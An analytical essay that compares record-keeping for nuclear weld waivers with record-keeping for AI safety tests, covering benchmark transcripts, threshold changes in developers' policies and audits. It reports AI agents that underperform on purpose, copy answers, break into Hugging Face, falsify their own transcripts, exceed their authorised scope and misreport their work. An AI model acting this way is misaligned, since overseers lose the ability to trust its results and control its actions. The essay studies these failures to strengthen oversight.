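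NRC officials said at the meeting that they would not approve any plan that failed to show the welding was safe. Jay Collins, an NRC materials engineer, wanted detailed information about the tests on Holtec's own materials and on any others it might find.

Opponents of the restart wanted the NRC to refuse, arguing that Holtec was repairing important components it should replace. Kevin Kamps of the campaign group Beyond Nuclear told the company, "You're trying to recreate evidence that you apparently have lost, incredibly." Beyond Nuclear's *Yet more safety significant snafus at Palisades* (2026) includes an advisory issued before the meeting that anticipated a delay of several months.

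Kamps's description is fair, but it does not by itself rule out the plan. No test can now establish how many hours the welds spent in a furnace half a century ago. Framatome could, however, try to show through tests that the steel would be tough enough whatever the number was. If it succeeded, the lost figure would no longer matter.

In Michigan Public's *Regulators asking for more details on Palisades repairs as restart timeline stretches* (2026), Alan Blind, a retired nuclear engineer who used to work at Palisades, objects that Holtec carries out repairs first and seeks approval afterwards. Holtec called the meeting part of the standard regulatory process. The wording of paragraph (z) seems to favour Blind, since it requires authorisation before implementation. But when the NRC approved the lid repair on 1 May, Holtec had already done much of the work and made mistakes in it, so the agency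 evidently does not treat finished repairs in a shut-down plant as a bar to approval. A bad weld endangers nobody while the reactor has no fuel. Still, a finished repair makes a refusal much more expensive, which puts pressure on whoever has to judge the case.

Holtec filed its request under paragraph (z)(1) on 20 February, eleven days after the meeting. That choice meant it could not cite the cost of new nozzles or a later restart in support of the request. On 11 April the NRC asked how Holtec had identified the steel in the three nozzles. Holtec sent a revised answer on 27 April, while the request was still open.

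Workers began loading fuel at the start of September, according to Holtec. One fuel assembly tipped over during the work. The National's *Palisades recovers damaged nuclear fuel assembly, but critics of restart escalate concerns* (2026) reports that Holtec announced the assembly's recovery on 21 October, when the plant was still not running. Neither this article nor Michigan Public's September report mentions a ruling on the three welds. The NRC may well have settled the matter before fuel loading began, but the start of loading does not prove that it did or show its reasons.

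The NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2026), a letter to Holtec dated 13 October, describes signs that employees in the supply chain and quality assurance departments hesitated to raise safety concerns for fear of retaliation. Inspectors found no violations, and the agency remained confident in the restart, partly because other staff verify the work independently. Arnie Gundersen, a nuclear engineer who advises the plant's opponents, cited the finding among his reasons for calling the restart unsafe. His complaint is about the whole plant, not these nozzles, but staff in those two departments would normally be the ones to notice that a certificate is missing or does not match the metal. A technical case written to replace the certificate also needs people willing to say if it is weak.

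### When a sample can stand in for the part

An engineer has to know what the original material is before using a substitute. Holtec had told the NRC that its sample steel and the three nozzles met the same specification, and that the nozzles came from heat BT2615 (a heat is a batch of steel from a single melt). The NRC asked whether each nozzle was stamped with the heat number or linked to it in some other way. Holtec replied that the nozzles had no stamps and that it had relied on an as-built drawing of the pressurizer, which has a table listing each nozzle's heat number. So the technical case for one missing record depended on another record. That isn't improper, but if the table is wrong, Holtec has compared its sample with the wrong steel.

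Meeting the same specification is not enough either, because two heats can differ and still both be within its limits. Testing ten pieces cut from one heat shows how much that heat varies, but very little about how it compares with another. Suppose, in an invented case, that the steel must absorb 40 joules in an impact test, and that the average for a heat typically varies by 15 joules (one standard deviation) from one heat to the next. The difference between two heats chosen at random then has a standard deviation of 15 × √2, or about 21 joules. If the sample heat averages 60 joules and the engineer knows nothing else, the chance that the original heat falls below 40 is roughly one in six. If the sample averages 100 joules, the chance is about 1 in 400. A substitute heat can therefore be good evidence about the original if it passes by a wide margin, but it is weak evidence if it only just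 passes.

The sample must also have had the right heat treatment, and more is not always more cautious. An older version of the welding rules that Holtec used on the reactor lid required test pieces to have at least as much heat treatment as the real metal. Under the current version, heat treatment is optional, but it must not exceed what the real metal received. The NRC records that Holtec said the change corrected a way in which the older rule was not cautious enough. This is probably because the test compares metal next to the new weld with the metal around it, and too much heat treatment would lower the standard set by the surrounding metal. When the hours are unknown, as they are for the pressurizer nozzles, an engineer would do best to treat samples for a range of times, including more hours than the factory could reasonably have applied, and check whether any fail.

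In the same approval, the NRC accepted an argument in place of missing evidence about the lid itself. Holtec had the lid's material test reports, but they did not show whether the steelmaker had used a "fine grain practice", a way of making steel that generally improves its toughness. The welding rules required this practice for the lid's grade of steel. Holtec relied on a report by the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, which found that grade essentially identical in composition and mechanical properties to another, provided that the makers had hardened and tempered both. The welding rules permit plates of the other grade made before 1987, when the code began to require a fine grain practice for it.

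This shows that the rules already allow the same uncertainty in a nearly identical steel, not that the lid has a fine grain. It is a good argument only if the rules were right to allow that uncertainty. The NRC also cited impact tests showing that Holtec's welding procedure produced tough enough metal beside the weld.

### Keeping a waiver from becoming permanent

Workers had expanded the tube of one of the lid's nozzles in the wrong place, then expanded it again in the right place. An inspection later found an indication on the outside that the available methods could not fully characterise, so its size could not be compared with the code's limits. Holtec analysed a flaw meant to be at least as bad as the real one and asked to run the nozzle for one operating cycle, the period between refuellings. The NRC approved the request.

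The same nozzle has a better understood problem. This type of weld tends to leave a small defect, at most 0.10 inches (2.5 mm) deep, where three metals meet. Holtec assumed a defect of that depth all the way round. Its smallest calculated margin against fracture was 2.5, where the code requires 1.41, and its margin against overload was 1.11, where the code requires 1.0. The NRC accepted this analysis up to the end of the plant's licence in 2031, whereas the acceptance for the signal that nobody could explain was limited to one cycle. It seems sensible to set a later expiry date when the type of defect and its maximum size are known.

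Later inspections can serve part of the same purpose. When inspectors find a flaw beyond the ordinary limits and an analysis shows it is tolerable, the mechanical engineers' code lets the part stay in service, but inspectors must examine that area again. NASA's standard also limits how long permissions last. Waivers that predate the standard stay in force until the date on the request, unless an official cancels them sooner, and a "real-time" waiver covers only a short-term, unforeseen operational need.

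An expiry date forces a new decision, but the regulator can approve another exemption each time. The NRC granted Palisades three successive exemptions related to working hours during the restart. The second ended on 6 March 2026 and the third began on 4 April. Holtec promised more measures against fatigue with each one, and the NRC noted that fatigue is cumulative and that it judged each request on its own facts. That is better than automatic renewal, but workers on the site might reasonably have questioned whether the exemptions were temporary.

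An expiry date has a further weakness when records are lost, because they will still be missing when the date arrives. The delay is useful only if someone runs a check in the meantime that could show the original assumption was wrong. Ultrasonic inspection of the pressurizer nozzles could lower the risk by finding a crack before it grew dangerous, but it would not show whether long heat treatment had made the steel less tough. Twenty years of clean scans would therefore leave Holtec's assumption about the steel almost untested. If a crew ever replaced one of the nozzles, a test on metal cut from it would be far more informative.

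The file should therefore name the result or event that will end the waiver, such as a test on the real metal, a flaw above a stated size, or replacement of the part. If there is no such event, the waiver is effectively permanent, and the official who accepts the risk should accept it for the remaining life of the part.

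## The case for keeping the evidence when AI safety tests or thresholds change

By the time anyone questions a change to an AI safety test, the developer may have trained the model further, replaced the scorer and dropped some of the tasks, so nobody can work out how the old model would have done under the new rules. An engineer who has lost a weld's certificate, by contrast, can usually still measure the weld. Some people want AI developers to keep an audit trail, a dated, protected record from which an outsider can reconstruct a result and the decision based on it. They mostly accept that tests have to change, but they object when a developer changes a test and keeps only the verdict.

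Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make the broadest version of the argument in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They propose that independent auditors with access to confidential material check the safety claims of the most advanced AI developers. Users, insurers and governments can't judge those claims from public information, because much of the relevant detail is confidential for good reasons, and other industries have had bad experiences with companies that check their own work. The auditors would apply criteria fixed in advance, but could choose their own metrics and widen an audit if they found something unexpected. They would record their procedures, evidence, criteria and the reasons for their main judgements in enough detail for another auditor to repeat the work. Brundage and colleagues concede that no generally accepted, detailed set of criteria exists yet, so early auditors will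 probably have to revise theirs, which would make a record of each revision more useful.

LaRoche (2026) argues in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that new laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to report certain safety incidents but do not settle what investigation follows or what evidence the developers must keep. On his reading, a developer could report an incident on time and then delete the transcripts in a routine clear-out without breaching its duty to report. Changed thresholds are in one way harder to deal with than incidents, because when a developer raises a limit and a model passes, there may be no event to prompt anyone to save the files. After an incident, people at least know that something happened and may think to do so.

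### What transcripts revealed about one benchmark

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides the best experimental support for keeping transcripts. An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions, such as searching a database or running code. Evaluators commonly report only whether an agent finished each task. Kirgis and colleagues argue that this leaves unchecked whether the score reflects the agent's ability, whether that ability would carry over to real use, and whether the agent did anything dangerous along the way.

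The researchers tested the argument on τ-Bench Airline, a set of 50 tasks in which an agent converses with a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings, and follows the airline's written policy. They used results from 13 models and a demanding measure called pass^5, the share of tasks on which an agent would succeed in five out of five attempts. For each task, they estimated the chance of five successes as C(c,5)/C(n,5), the number of ways to pick five of the c successful runs divided by the number of ways to pick five of all n runs.

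The researchers first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, and for tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively worse, since either pattern suggests a fault in the task. Two AI models then read the prompt, the transcript, the agent's answer and the answer key, but not the recorded mark, and judged whether the answer deserved a pass. The researchers also checked each task by hand and found faults in 25 of the 50. In nine, the answer key contradicted the airline policy that the agent had to follow. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing those 25 tasks raised average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%.

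These two averages imply that agents scored about 1.6% on the faulty half (2 × 20.8 − 40.0), so the original benchmark failed agents on those tasks almost regardless of what they did. The correction is also biased, because the search began with tasks that agents failed and so was better suited to finding wrongly failed answers than wrongly passed ones. A search for undeserved passes might have lowered the corrected average. The faults seem real, since the researchers later learned that another team had found many of the same ones.

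A developer that underrates a model on a test of weapons knowledge may release it without the safeguards that the developer's own policy calls for, whereas an airline that underrates a chatbot loses little. Kirgis and colleagues collect further cases of underrating, including a scoring bug in a set of software tasks that lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's result by 16%. In another case, OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning that it should answer some physics questions wrongly because doing too well would count against it. They also report cases of overrating, in which coding agents found the finished solution in a project's version history and copied it. Copying earns full marks but shows little about whether the agents could have written the solution themselves.

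The transcripts also showed how often agents gave in to pressure from customers, which the benchmark's designers had not scored. On 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer had instructions to push for an exception to the policy. Kirgis and colleagues had an AI model search those transcripts for cases in which the agent gave in and granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in. A developer that later added resistance to pressure to its acceptance criteria could have measured it from old transcripts, if it had kept them.

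Kirgis and colleagues accept in principle that better tests would make reading transcripts unnecessary, but they doubt that any designer can foresee every shortcut a capable agent will find in a long task. A more troublesome objection is that AI models do much of the reading and make mistakes of their own. The researchers answer that spotting one kind of behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than completing the task. They also want people to check a sample of the AI's labels, ideally on transcripts that nobody used to write the AI's instructions. This seems a fair answer for common faults, but it is weaker for rare ones, because a small sample may contain none.

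### What an average leaves out

When a developer changes a test partway through, a nearly unchanged average score isn't enough to show that the change made little difference, as Reynolds (2026) explains in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*. If 100 tasks are scored from 0 to 1 before and after a change in test conditions and the average stays the same, every task's score may have stayed the same, or 50 may have risen by 0.20 while the other 50 fell by 0.20. The average doesn't show which happened, and a developer that later drops some of the tasks could get quite different results in the two cases.

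Reynolds gives an example from an earlier study that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 pairings of a model with a benchmark, the median net change in score was 0.68 percentage points, so performance looked stable. But in the median pairing, scores on individual questions moved by an average of 6.78 points, about ten times as much, and the rises and falls largely cancelled out. He warns against treating the 32 pairings as independent confirmations, because they share questions and related models.

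An average success rate also doesn't show how reliably an agent solves each task. An agent that succeeds in half of all its runs may solve half the tasks every time or every task half the time. Its pass^5, the chance that it solves a task in all five of five attempts, is 50% in the first case and about 3% (0.5 to the fifth power) in the second. If a developer changes its criterion from average success to reliable success, it needs the result of every attempt at every task to find out how earlier models would have fared.

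Reynolds therefore wants evaluators to keep the outputs and scores for each task, along with the prompts, the tools, the scorer's decisions, the exact build of the model, and a record of the earlier versions it came from. He asks that somebody be able to check the particular claim the developer later makes, which doesn't require publishing everything. Controlled access or an independent auditor could be enough. Kirgis and colleagues likewise propose gated access to transcripts to address worries about trade secrets and privacy.

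### What the file would contain

Under these proposals, the file for a changed test or threshold would look roughly like the one below. The entries on criteria, reasons and dissent are adapted from what Brundage and colleagues want in an audit record, while the approval entry is closer to the two signatures on a NASA waiver.

| Record | What a later reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint identity and lineage | Establish which model the result describes, and whether the developer trained it further before release |
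| Prompts, tools and limits on time or computing | Repeat the test, or see how the conditions differed from a later one |
| Number of attempts allowed and made | Distinguish steady ability from occasional success |
| Transcripts | Check whether the model solved the task, cheated, refused or met a broken tool |
| Scorer version, marking rules and each decision | Separate a change in the model from a change in the marking |
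| Old and new criterion, with dates | Compare a result with the limit in force on the day of the test |
| Reason for the change, with its evidence | Judge whether the reason is sound and whether it came before or after the result |
| Who approved the change | Find out who accepted the added risk, and what stake they had in the release |
| Dissent | See which objections people raised and how the developer answered them |

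A developer can relax a safety test just by reducing the number of attempts it allows. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of getting past a safeguard on any one attempt. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Cutting the test from ten attempts to one would lower the success rate from about 40% to 5% without any change to the model or the stated limit. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) would not count a high attack success rate as stronger evidence if its source left the number of attempts or the identity of the scorer unclear. They want evaluators to fix the number of attempts beforehand and lock the version of the test.

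Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate specify the model version, safety settings and form of deployment it covers, and be downgraded automatically after a material change. They acknowledge that experts disagree about how large a change must be to count as material. Reynolds takes a similar position but would not have evaluators start over after each update. They can often reuse task definitions and scoring rules, but claims about what the model does need new evidence if the build has changed materially.

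Dissent is the entry a developer is most likely to leave out. Under the auditing proposal, a company could object to an auditor's draft findings, and the auditors would record the objections and include them in the final audit record where appropriate. It would make sense to treat objections from the developer's own staff the same way when managers propose raising a limit. An empty entry could still mean that everyone agreed or that some people were afraid to speak, as NRC inspectors suspected in two departments at the Palisades nuclear plant.

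### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a developer has promised to add safeguards to any model that solves more than 20% of a set of 200 tasks that test for hazardous capabilities. A new model solves 58 of them, or 29%. The developer then raises the limit to 35%, saying the tasks were easier than their designers intended, and reports that the model is "below threshold".

A common way to work out which underlying success rates are consistent with 58 successes is the Wilson interval:

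(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate of 0.29, n is the 200 tasks, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from 23.2% to 35.6%. The whole interval is above the old limit of 20%, so chance would not easily explain why the model exceeded it. The interval also extends past the new limit of 35%, so the model has not cleared that limit with confidence. The phrase "below threshold" is accurate, since 29% is less than 35%, but it leaves out both of these facts.

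A reader with the transcripts and the scorer's decisions could also check the scoring. If she found that the scorer had wrongly credited two of the 58 solutions, the top of the interval would drop to 34.6% and the model would meet the new limit. If the scorer had instead missed some correct solutions, the model would be further from meeting it. The result against the old limit is harder to overturn, because the bottom of the interval would reach 20% only if the scorer had wrongly credited seven solutions.

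The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent, meaning that, given the model's overall rate, success on one task does not help predict success on another. Real test sets often break this assumption. Suppose the 200 tasks are 40 problems in five versions each, and that results within a problem have a correlation of 0.5. The test then carries about as much information as 67 independent tasks (200 divided by 1 + 4 × 0.5), and the interval widens to between 19.5% and 40.8%. The model's score is still over the old limit, but its underlying rate might not be. A reader cannot work out this wider interval from the total of 58 out of 200 without also knowing which tasks are versions of the same problem.

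The choice of interval also matters. The 95% Wilson interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. A developer might reasonably say that it only cares whether the rate is below 35%, and allow the whole 5% at the upper end. The upper bound is then 34.5%, and the model meets the new limit. Statisticians use both methods, so an outsider has no technical ground for rejecting either, but she has good reason to care whether the developer chose before or after it saw the 58. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors register their questions, metrics and success criteria before the results are known, as scientists do in many trials.

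Reynolds applies a rule of this kind to an invented case about a law firm's AI research assistant. The firm decides in advance to tolerate defects in at most 3% of finished memos. It also rules out any memo that still has an untraceable citation. If the upper bound on the defect rate is below 3%, the evidence supports using the assistant; if the lower bound is above 3%, the evidence counts against it; otherwise the question is unresolved. In one condition, reviewers leave defects in two of 200 memos, but the upper bound is 3.11%, so the firm treats the claim as unresolved and may collect more cases. Under the same rule, using the two-sided interval, a result of 58 out of 200 counts against the claim that the model is under 20% and leaves the claim that it is under 35% unresolved. The developer could resolve the second claim by testing the model on more tasks.

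The developer may have had a good reason to raise the limit. For example, it might have run a trial in which untrained volunteers used a model that scored 35% and got no measurable help from it with dangerous laboratory work. But Reynolds mainly argues that two sound studies don't automatically combine into a sound conclusion. He would compare the system each study tested, the cases it covered, the conditions, the outcome it measured and the period. If the volunteers used an older model without web search, and the new model has web search and better tools, the trial doesn't support the new limit until someone shows that the difference is harmless. Nobody can notice this mismatch unless the file includes the trial's details.

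### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff members of METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, and a colleague from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They relied on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on an unauthorised message board, and on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They established that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack, and they judged that the attack's main aim was to learn how the test's scorer worked, more than to steal answers. But their data lacked a small part of the relevant messages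 and activity, and OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only for their third visit, after they had noted gaps. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small falsifications, where an agent appeared to run one command but had actually run another. They could not explain why many agents stopped early on 12 July. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and their scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and earlier incidents in training. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although the investigators state that no redactions beyond those they noted were important to their conclusions.

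The falsified transcripts raise a problem that welding inspectors never had to consider, because a weld cannot alter its own X-ray. An agent with enough access to its test environment may be able to alter the record of what it did. A developer that wants a reliable record therefore has to capture the commands during the test, store them somewhere the tested model cannot write to, and compare that copy with the transcript. A copy made after the test would reproduce any falsification.

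According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR wants independent investigators of serious incidents to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would deal with the cause. Investigators can't answer these questions from test transcripts alone. They would also need to trace the checkpoint's lineage back through its training and have some record of what the developer rewarded at each stage.

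### Who keeps the file

It makes sense for the developer to keep most of these records, but not necessarily all of them. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, retain or train on an auditor's test questions and the model's answers without the auditor's consent. Otherwise the model might learn the test, and its next score would mean little. The auditor then has to store those transcripts, and somebody has to decide what happens to them if the auditor closes or the contract ends.

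Reynolds divides the evidence between the developer and the organisation that uses the model. The developer knows the exact build, the prompts and the marking rules. A hospital or a law firm knows what it asks the model to do, how its staff check the answers and which errors get through. If the developer changes the model without telling the hospital, the hospital's own test results may be for a model it no longer uses, and it has no way to know. Everyone who holds part of the evidence therefore needs to label it with the same checkpoint name, test version and dates. Otherwise, a later investigator may be unable to match an auditor's transcripts to the model that produced them.

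## The case for letting AI developers revise tests and limit what they keep

AI developers have to write safety tests for products that change within months, whereas weld inspectors look for much the same cracks today as they did in 1975. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, large language models were mostly chat interfaces. By February 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out long series of actions. People who want developers to be free to revise their tests argue that nobody in 2023 could have set the right limits for such systems, so a rule against changing those limits would only have preserved early guesses. The argument for limiting what developers keep is that a complete archive could be dangerous, intrusive or expensive.

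### Tests that stop being informative

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a post announcing a rewrite of the policy, describes a problem with the company's capability thresholds. Anthropic had hoped that fixed thresholds would create agreement about when models needed stronger safeguards. In practice, some models clearly came close to a threshold, and Anthropic could not tell whether they had passed it. It added the safeguards as a precaution, but its uncertainty left it with a weak argument for asking other companies or governments to act.

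Anthropic's main example was biology. Its models now pass most of the quick, easy tests it can run, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the passes don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

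A test can lose its value as models improve, even if nobody changes the test. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and that dangerous models pass a biology test 95% of the time. If only 10% of harmless models pass, a pass raises the chance that the model is dangerous to about 70% (0.19 / (0.19 + 0.08)). If models improve generally until 90% of harmless ones pass, the same result raises it only to about 21%. The developer then learns almost nothing from the test and has good reason to replace it.

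Choosing a replacement is harder. Anthropic's policy used to require a written case about the risks of a model pursuing the wrong goals once the model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) stated on its page of policy updates that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but conceded that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore didn't rely on those assessments alone, and published an external version of a report on the model's potential for sabotage.

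One subjective method is to ask the developer's own researchers whether the model could do a junior colleague's job. A later reader can judge such a survey only if the developer keeps the exact question, the number of people it asked, how it chose them and what they answered. If 20 people answer and none says yes, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar staff who would say yes is about 14% (1 − 0.05^(1/20)). This figure measures opinion in the company, and all 20 may share a blind spot or an interest in a release. If the threshold changes, nobody can re-score the answers, because the staff answered a question about the old threshold.

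Developers can also add new tests without dropping every old one. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the company checks the model against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) from earlier testing periods. A developer learns little about new attacks when an old one fails, but knows that something has got worse when one succeeds.

### The incentive to be vague

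If critics treat every revision as a broken promise, a developer is safest writing thresholds so vague that no result can contradict them. A precise threshold is more useful to outsiders, but the developer will probably have to correct it.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a good example. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy described AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either progress in AI capabilities or researchers' productivity, and twice the research effort does not necessarily bring twice the progress. In April 2026 Anthropic specified that it meant capabilities. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, gives an example in which a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency. The combined gain is ninefold, so two years' progress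 in one would be about 81-fold.

The July version also settled a case that the earlier wording had missed, in which progress would have slowed to half its usual pace but AI tools double it, keeping the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because one could expect the trend to continue rather than speed up. A critic might call that a relaxation, since the AI tools are responsible for half the progress. She can make that criticism because Anthropic published its reason for the change and had defined the threshold specifically enough to need amending, which a promise to act when AI research became "very advanced" would not have been.

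Still, the freedom to revise tests does not guarantee precision. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped requiring evaluations specified in advance and began asking for an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold. It explained that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It also dropped a required sixfold buffer between current models and the danger level, because the science could not support a confident figure. Both reasons are plausible, but the changes left outsiders with fewer numbers to check.

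OpenAI made a similar change to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. It cut four risk levels to two, High and Critical. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that one could call Low and Medium useless, since everyone agreed that OpenAI could release a Medium model, but he had found them helpful for comparing models. OpenAI also removed persuasion as a category because it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, an argument he found unconvincing. Another critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, thought the new structure more sensible but objected that the safeguards sections generally gave no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

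The incentive argument is therefore a good reason not to punish revision, but it only weakly supports leaving revisions unrecorded. A dated entry with the old wording, the new wording and the reason for the change takes an afternoon to write. Developers with precise thresholds benefit most from such an entry, because readers can see that the change was a correction.

### When the promise changes too

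The immaturity of a test justifies revising it, but is a weaker reason for revising what the developer will do about a bad result. Anthropic also revised the latter in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, says the company had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment.

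Anthropic's main reason for dropping its pledge was that if one careful developer paused while the rest carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. It also doubted that one company could meet the security requirements it had foreseen for later models without help from governments. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and defined the later safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy. That is a fair point in its favour, because outsiders would have found a weakened definition harder to notice than a dropped promise.

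Version 3.4 contains narrower promises about models that cross the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. Anthropic remains free to pause in other cases. But both promises depend on its judgement of its competitors, and it admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either promise applies.

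Holden Karnofsky defends Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expects the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, but points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This answers the charge that Anthropic broke its word, but it also means that the original pledge offered less protection than many readers thought.

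OpenAI reserved a similar freedom in 2025, in case a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, "publicly acknowledge" the adjustment, assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025). This resembles a waiver, except that OpenAI would approve its own request and did not promise to publish the assessment.

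### What Anthropic published and whom it assessed again

Anthropic documents its policy changes fairly well. It publishes dated versions back to 2023, a changelog with reasons, and marked-up comparisons for several of the smaller revisions. For version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite, it published an explanation instead of a comparison. Readers can therefore work out which rule applied on a given day.

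This openness is most useful when the timing of a change looks awkward. In May 2025, the same month it first activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security part of that standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated or state-controlled insiders. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat involved many people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than theft to make this possible. Whether or not that argument is right, outsiders can read both it and the narrower standard in the changelog.

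In 2024 Anthropic also listed several of its own lapses. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had replaced the autonomy tasks in the policy with others it thought better, although one could read the policy as requiring an amendment first. Some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it try several times, and the tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer. The company judged that all of this posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. Companies can admit lapses more easily when there is no penalty, which is another point in favour of flexibility. But readers largely had to trust Anthropic's judgment that the risk was minimal.

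Under the current policy, the main published record is the Risk Report, which Anthropic promises every three to six months. It must include evaluation results but need not include transcripts. Each report covers all publicly deployed models, so Anthropic reassesses models it accepted under an older version of the policy. It may analyse similar models together and does not have to repeat their old tests. It can leave out models it has withdrawn from public use.

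The changelog does not mention whether Anthropic compared earlier verdicts with each new threshold. The comparison would be informative for AI research, because version 3.4 has no threshold at the level of entry-level research. Its threshold for automated research requires either a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. Anthropic was hesitant about Opus 4.6 in February, but would presumably have found it much easier to conclude that the model fell below this threshold. The policy deals with sabotage by AI systems separately, and Anthropic notes that adding earlier or more measurable thresholds may be sensible.

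### OpenAI's changes after Hugging Face

A developer can also use its freedom to make its rules stricter. OpenAI did so in August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023, because models were approaching or reaching the critical levels it had imagined. OpenAI stressed that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in. The other main reason, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), was preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have Critical hacking ability.

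OpenAI had mainly monitored the work it thought riskiest, not every run in which a model used tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company admitted it had never monitored the model that escaped. The new rule requires OpenAI to monitor all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it covers every use with tools. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks while it strengthened its test environments.

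The company published the new monitoring rule, its reasons and a rough cost. It announced the rewrite of the framework before it had a new text to publish, so readers could not yet compare the old criteria with the new. The monitoring rule applies to existing models as capable as Sol, but only for future runs, and it does not reopen past safety verdicts.

OpenAI's earlier verdict on the model behind the Hugging Face break-in especially deserved another look. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026), a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI and Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog Midas Project, argued that the system already seemed to meet the Critical definition. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's specific questions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributed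 the incident mainly to an internal research model comparable in scale to Sol. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model the company had designated Critical, so the research model had not received that label. Withholding the label may be correct, since the definition requires an ability to find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. A written reassessment of the research model would let outsiders see why one successful attack did not meet that definition.

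### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, instead of revising its tests to avoid an inconvenient result, as critics of flexibility fear developers will always do. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the decision followed internal tests. In some of them the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and reporting its work to the user.

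Nobody is reported to have ordered this decision, and it came a day before OpenAI's developer conference, when a company would want a new model to present. It is evidence that a developer can hold to a criterion without being compelled to. It is weaker evidence of how developers act without outside scrutiny, because OpenAI was already being watched closely over the summer's break-ins.

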